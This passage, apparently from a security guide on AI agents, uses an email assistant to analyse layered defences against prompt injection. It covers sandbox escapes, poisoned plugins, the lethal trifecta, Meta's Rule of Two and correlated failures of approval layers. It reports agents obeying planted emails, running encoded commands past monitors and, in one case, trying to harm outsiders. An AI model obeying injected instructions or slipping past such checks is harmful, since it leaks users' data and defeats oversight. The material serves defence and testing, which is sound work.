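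The controls work only partly in sequence. The mail tool runs outside the sandbox, so the attacker can skip the fourth step and send the file by email. Vaughan (2026) writes that in Codex, a tight sandbox still confines an agent with permissive approval rules. This is true of commands that run inside the sandbox, but not of a mail tool or an MCP server outside it.

A sandbox failure can also let an attacker bypass the permission rules. Once the attacker's program has escaped to the host machine, it may find the mailbox token and send mail without going through the harness that checks recipients. A limit that the mail server enforces, such as a block on using that token to send mail outside the company, would still hold. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system, but doesn't by itself establish which actions it may take there.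 Companies should therefore enforce the most important limits at the service as well as in the harness.

Strong permissions can make up for a weak model better than the reverse, because they limit what a successful injection can do. If the assistant can read only the schedules and must get approval for new recipients, a successful injection might still produce a wrong delivery date or leak a schedule to the supplier. If it can read and send everything, a single successful injection can expose any customer's file.

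A malicious plugin enters at a different point from the email. If only its description is poisoned, the attack works only if the model follows the description, so the same controls apply as for the email. But if the plugin's code runs inside the harness, as it does in OpenClaw, it can act without going through the model and may bypass the checks on the model's tool calls. Plugin review is much more important in such a product, because few other controls can stop a malicious plugin that passes review.

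A software vulnerability can remove any of these controls, and the Claw Chain flaws affected several of them in one product. A penetration test should therefore try to break the controls as well as fool the model.

The attack can also continue after the last step. A stolen token may let the attacker back in without another injection, and a real conversation with a supplier helps the attacker write a more convincing email. If the assistant saved the planted instructions in its memory, they could restart the attack a week later.

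### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

This analysis has two well-known short versions. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, as the email assistant does. Together they let an attacker steal the data, and removing any one of them prevents this. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such attacks by closing the route through which the data left, which leaves the model as easy to fool as before.

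Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third element. An assistant that can delete files but can't contact anyone outside the company doesn't have the lethal trifecta, yet a planted email could make it destroy the company's records.

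Meta's own example is an email assistant, so the rule is easy to apply here.

| Property to remove | Change to the assistant | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders | It can't answer a new supplier, and a trusted supplier's hacked account still gets through |
| B | It has no access to real mail or files | It can't look up the delivery date |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | The employee has to review messages to everyone else |

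Restricting C is probably best for this assistant. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that people underestimate how many uses the trifecta restricts.

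Human approval is the usual way around the restriction. Evoke Security (2025) objects that it shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". The company sells security services, but most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command, which supports the objection.

The rule also doesn't guarantee safety, although Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels any two properties "Safe" and all three "Danger". Meta writes that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it, and that the rule doesn't replace least privilege. An agent without private data can still harm outsiders, as AISI's agents tried to do.

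It can also be difficult to tell whether an agent has a property. Before EchoLeak, a reviewer might have concluded that Copilot's chat window had no way to send data to a stranger. Both summaries help find dangerous designs early, but an assessor still has to test whether a property the vendor claims to have removed is really gone.

### When failure rates can be multiplied

Vendors sometimes argue that several imperfect layers together make a product very safe. Suppose the model obeys 2% of planted emails, the recipient rule accepts 10% of the attacker's addresses, and the employee approves 20% of the bad messages. Multiplying these rates gives 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0004, or one leak in 2,500 planted emails.

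The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one layer doesn't change the chance that another fails. The general formula for three layers is

P(all fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given that 1 failed) × P(3 fails, given that 1 and 2 failed)

Now suppose the recipient rule and the approval window both rely on the sender's display name, which an attacker can choose. Every address that gets past the rule then also fools the employee, so the last factor rises from 20% to 100%. The leak rate becomes 0.02 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.002, or one leak in 500 emails. This is five times the earlier rate, even though no layer has become worse on its own.

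Shan and colleagues' results show how far off such a calculation can be. With Claude Opus 4.6, their approval layer stopped half of the attacks that got past the model. At that rate, about 20 of the 39 attacks that got past DeepSeek V3.2 would have succeeded, but 38 did. This may be partly because the same disguise worked on both layers. DeepSeek carried out all three attacks that used encoded commands, and the approval layer's patterns didn't catch them. The numbers are small and come from separate runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

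The judge in *Claw-Eval* had a similar blind spot. It missed the same 12 of the 27 violations in its first reading and in its reading with the service logs. If the two readings had been independent, it would have missed about 5 in both. A company that uses one model as the agent and a closely related model as its reviewer might have the same problem.

Attackers make the layers more likely to fail together because they look for inputs that pass every layer. A message that resembles ordinary office mail may get past the classifier, lead the model to follow its instructions and seem harmless to the employee. Shared infrastructure also causes joint failures. In the Hugging Face incident, control of OpenAI's package service defeated two barriers at once.

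Dependence can also help the defender. If a company picks a second layer to catch what the first one misses, the combined failure rate can be lower than the product of the separate rates. A rule that checks the recipient's full address against a list is unaffected by how persuasive the email was, so it complements the model better than a second model that reads the same text.

An assessor can avoid the assumption by measuring the whole chain. If 1,000 planted emails hijack the model 20 times and the permission rules stop 18 of those attempts, the measured leak rate is 2 in 1,000. But 20 attempts are too few to estimate well how reliable the rules are. The assessor can get a larger sample by sending forbidden calls directly to the permission software. These should include calls from real hijacked runs, because calls that a tester invents may be easier to block.
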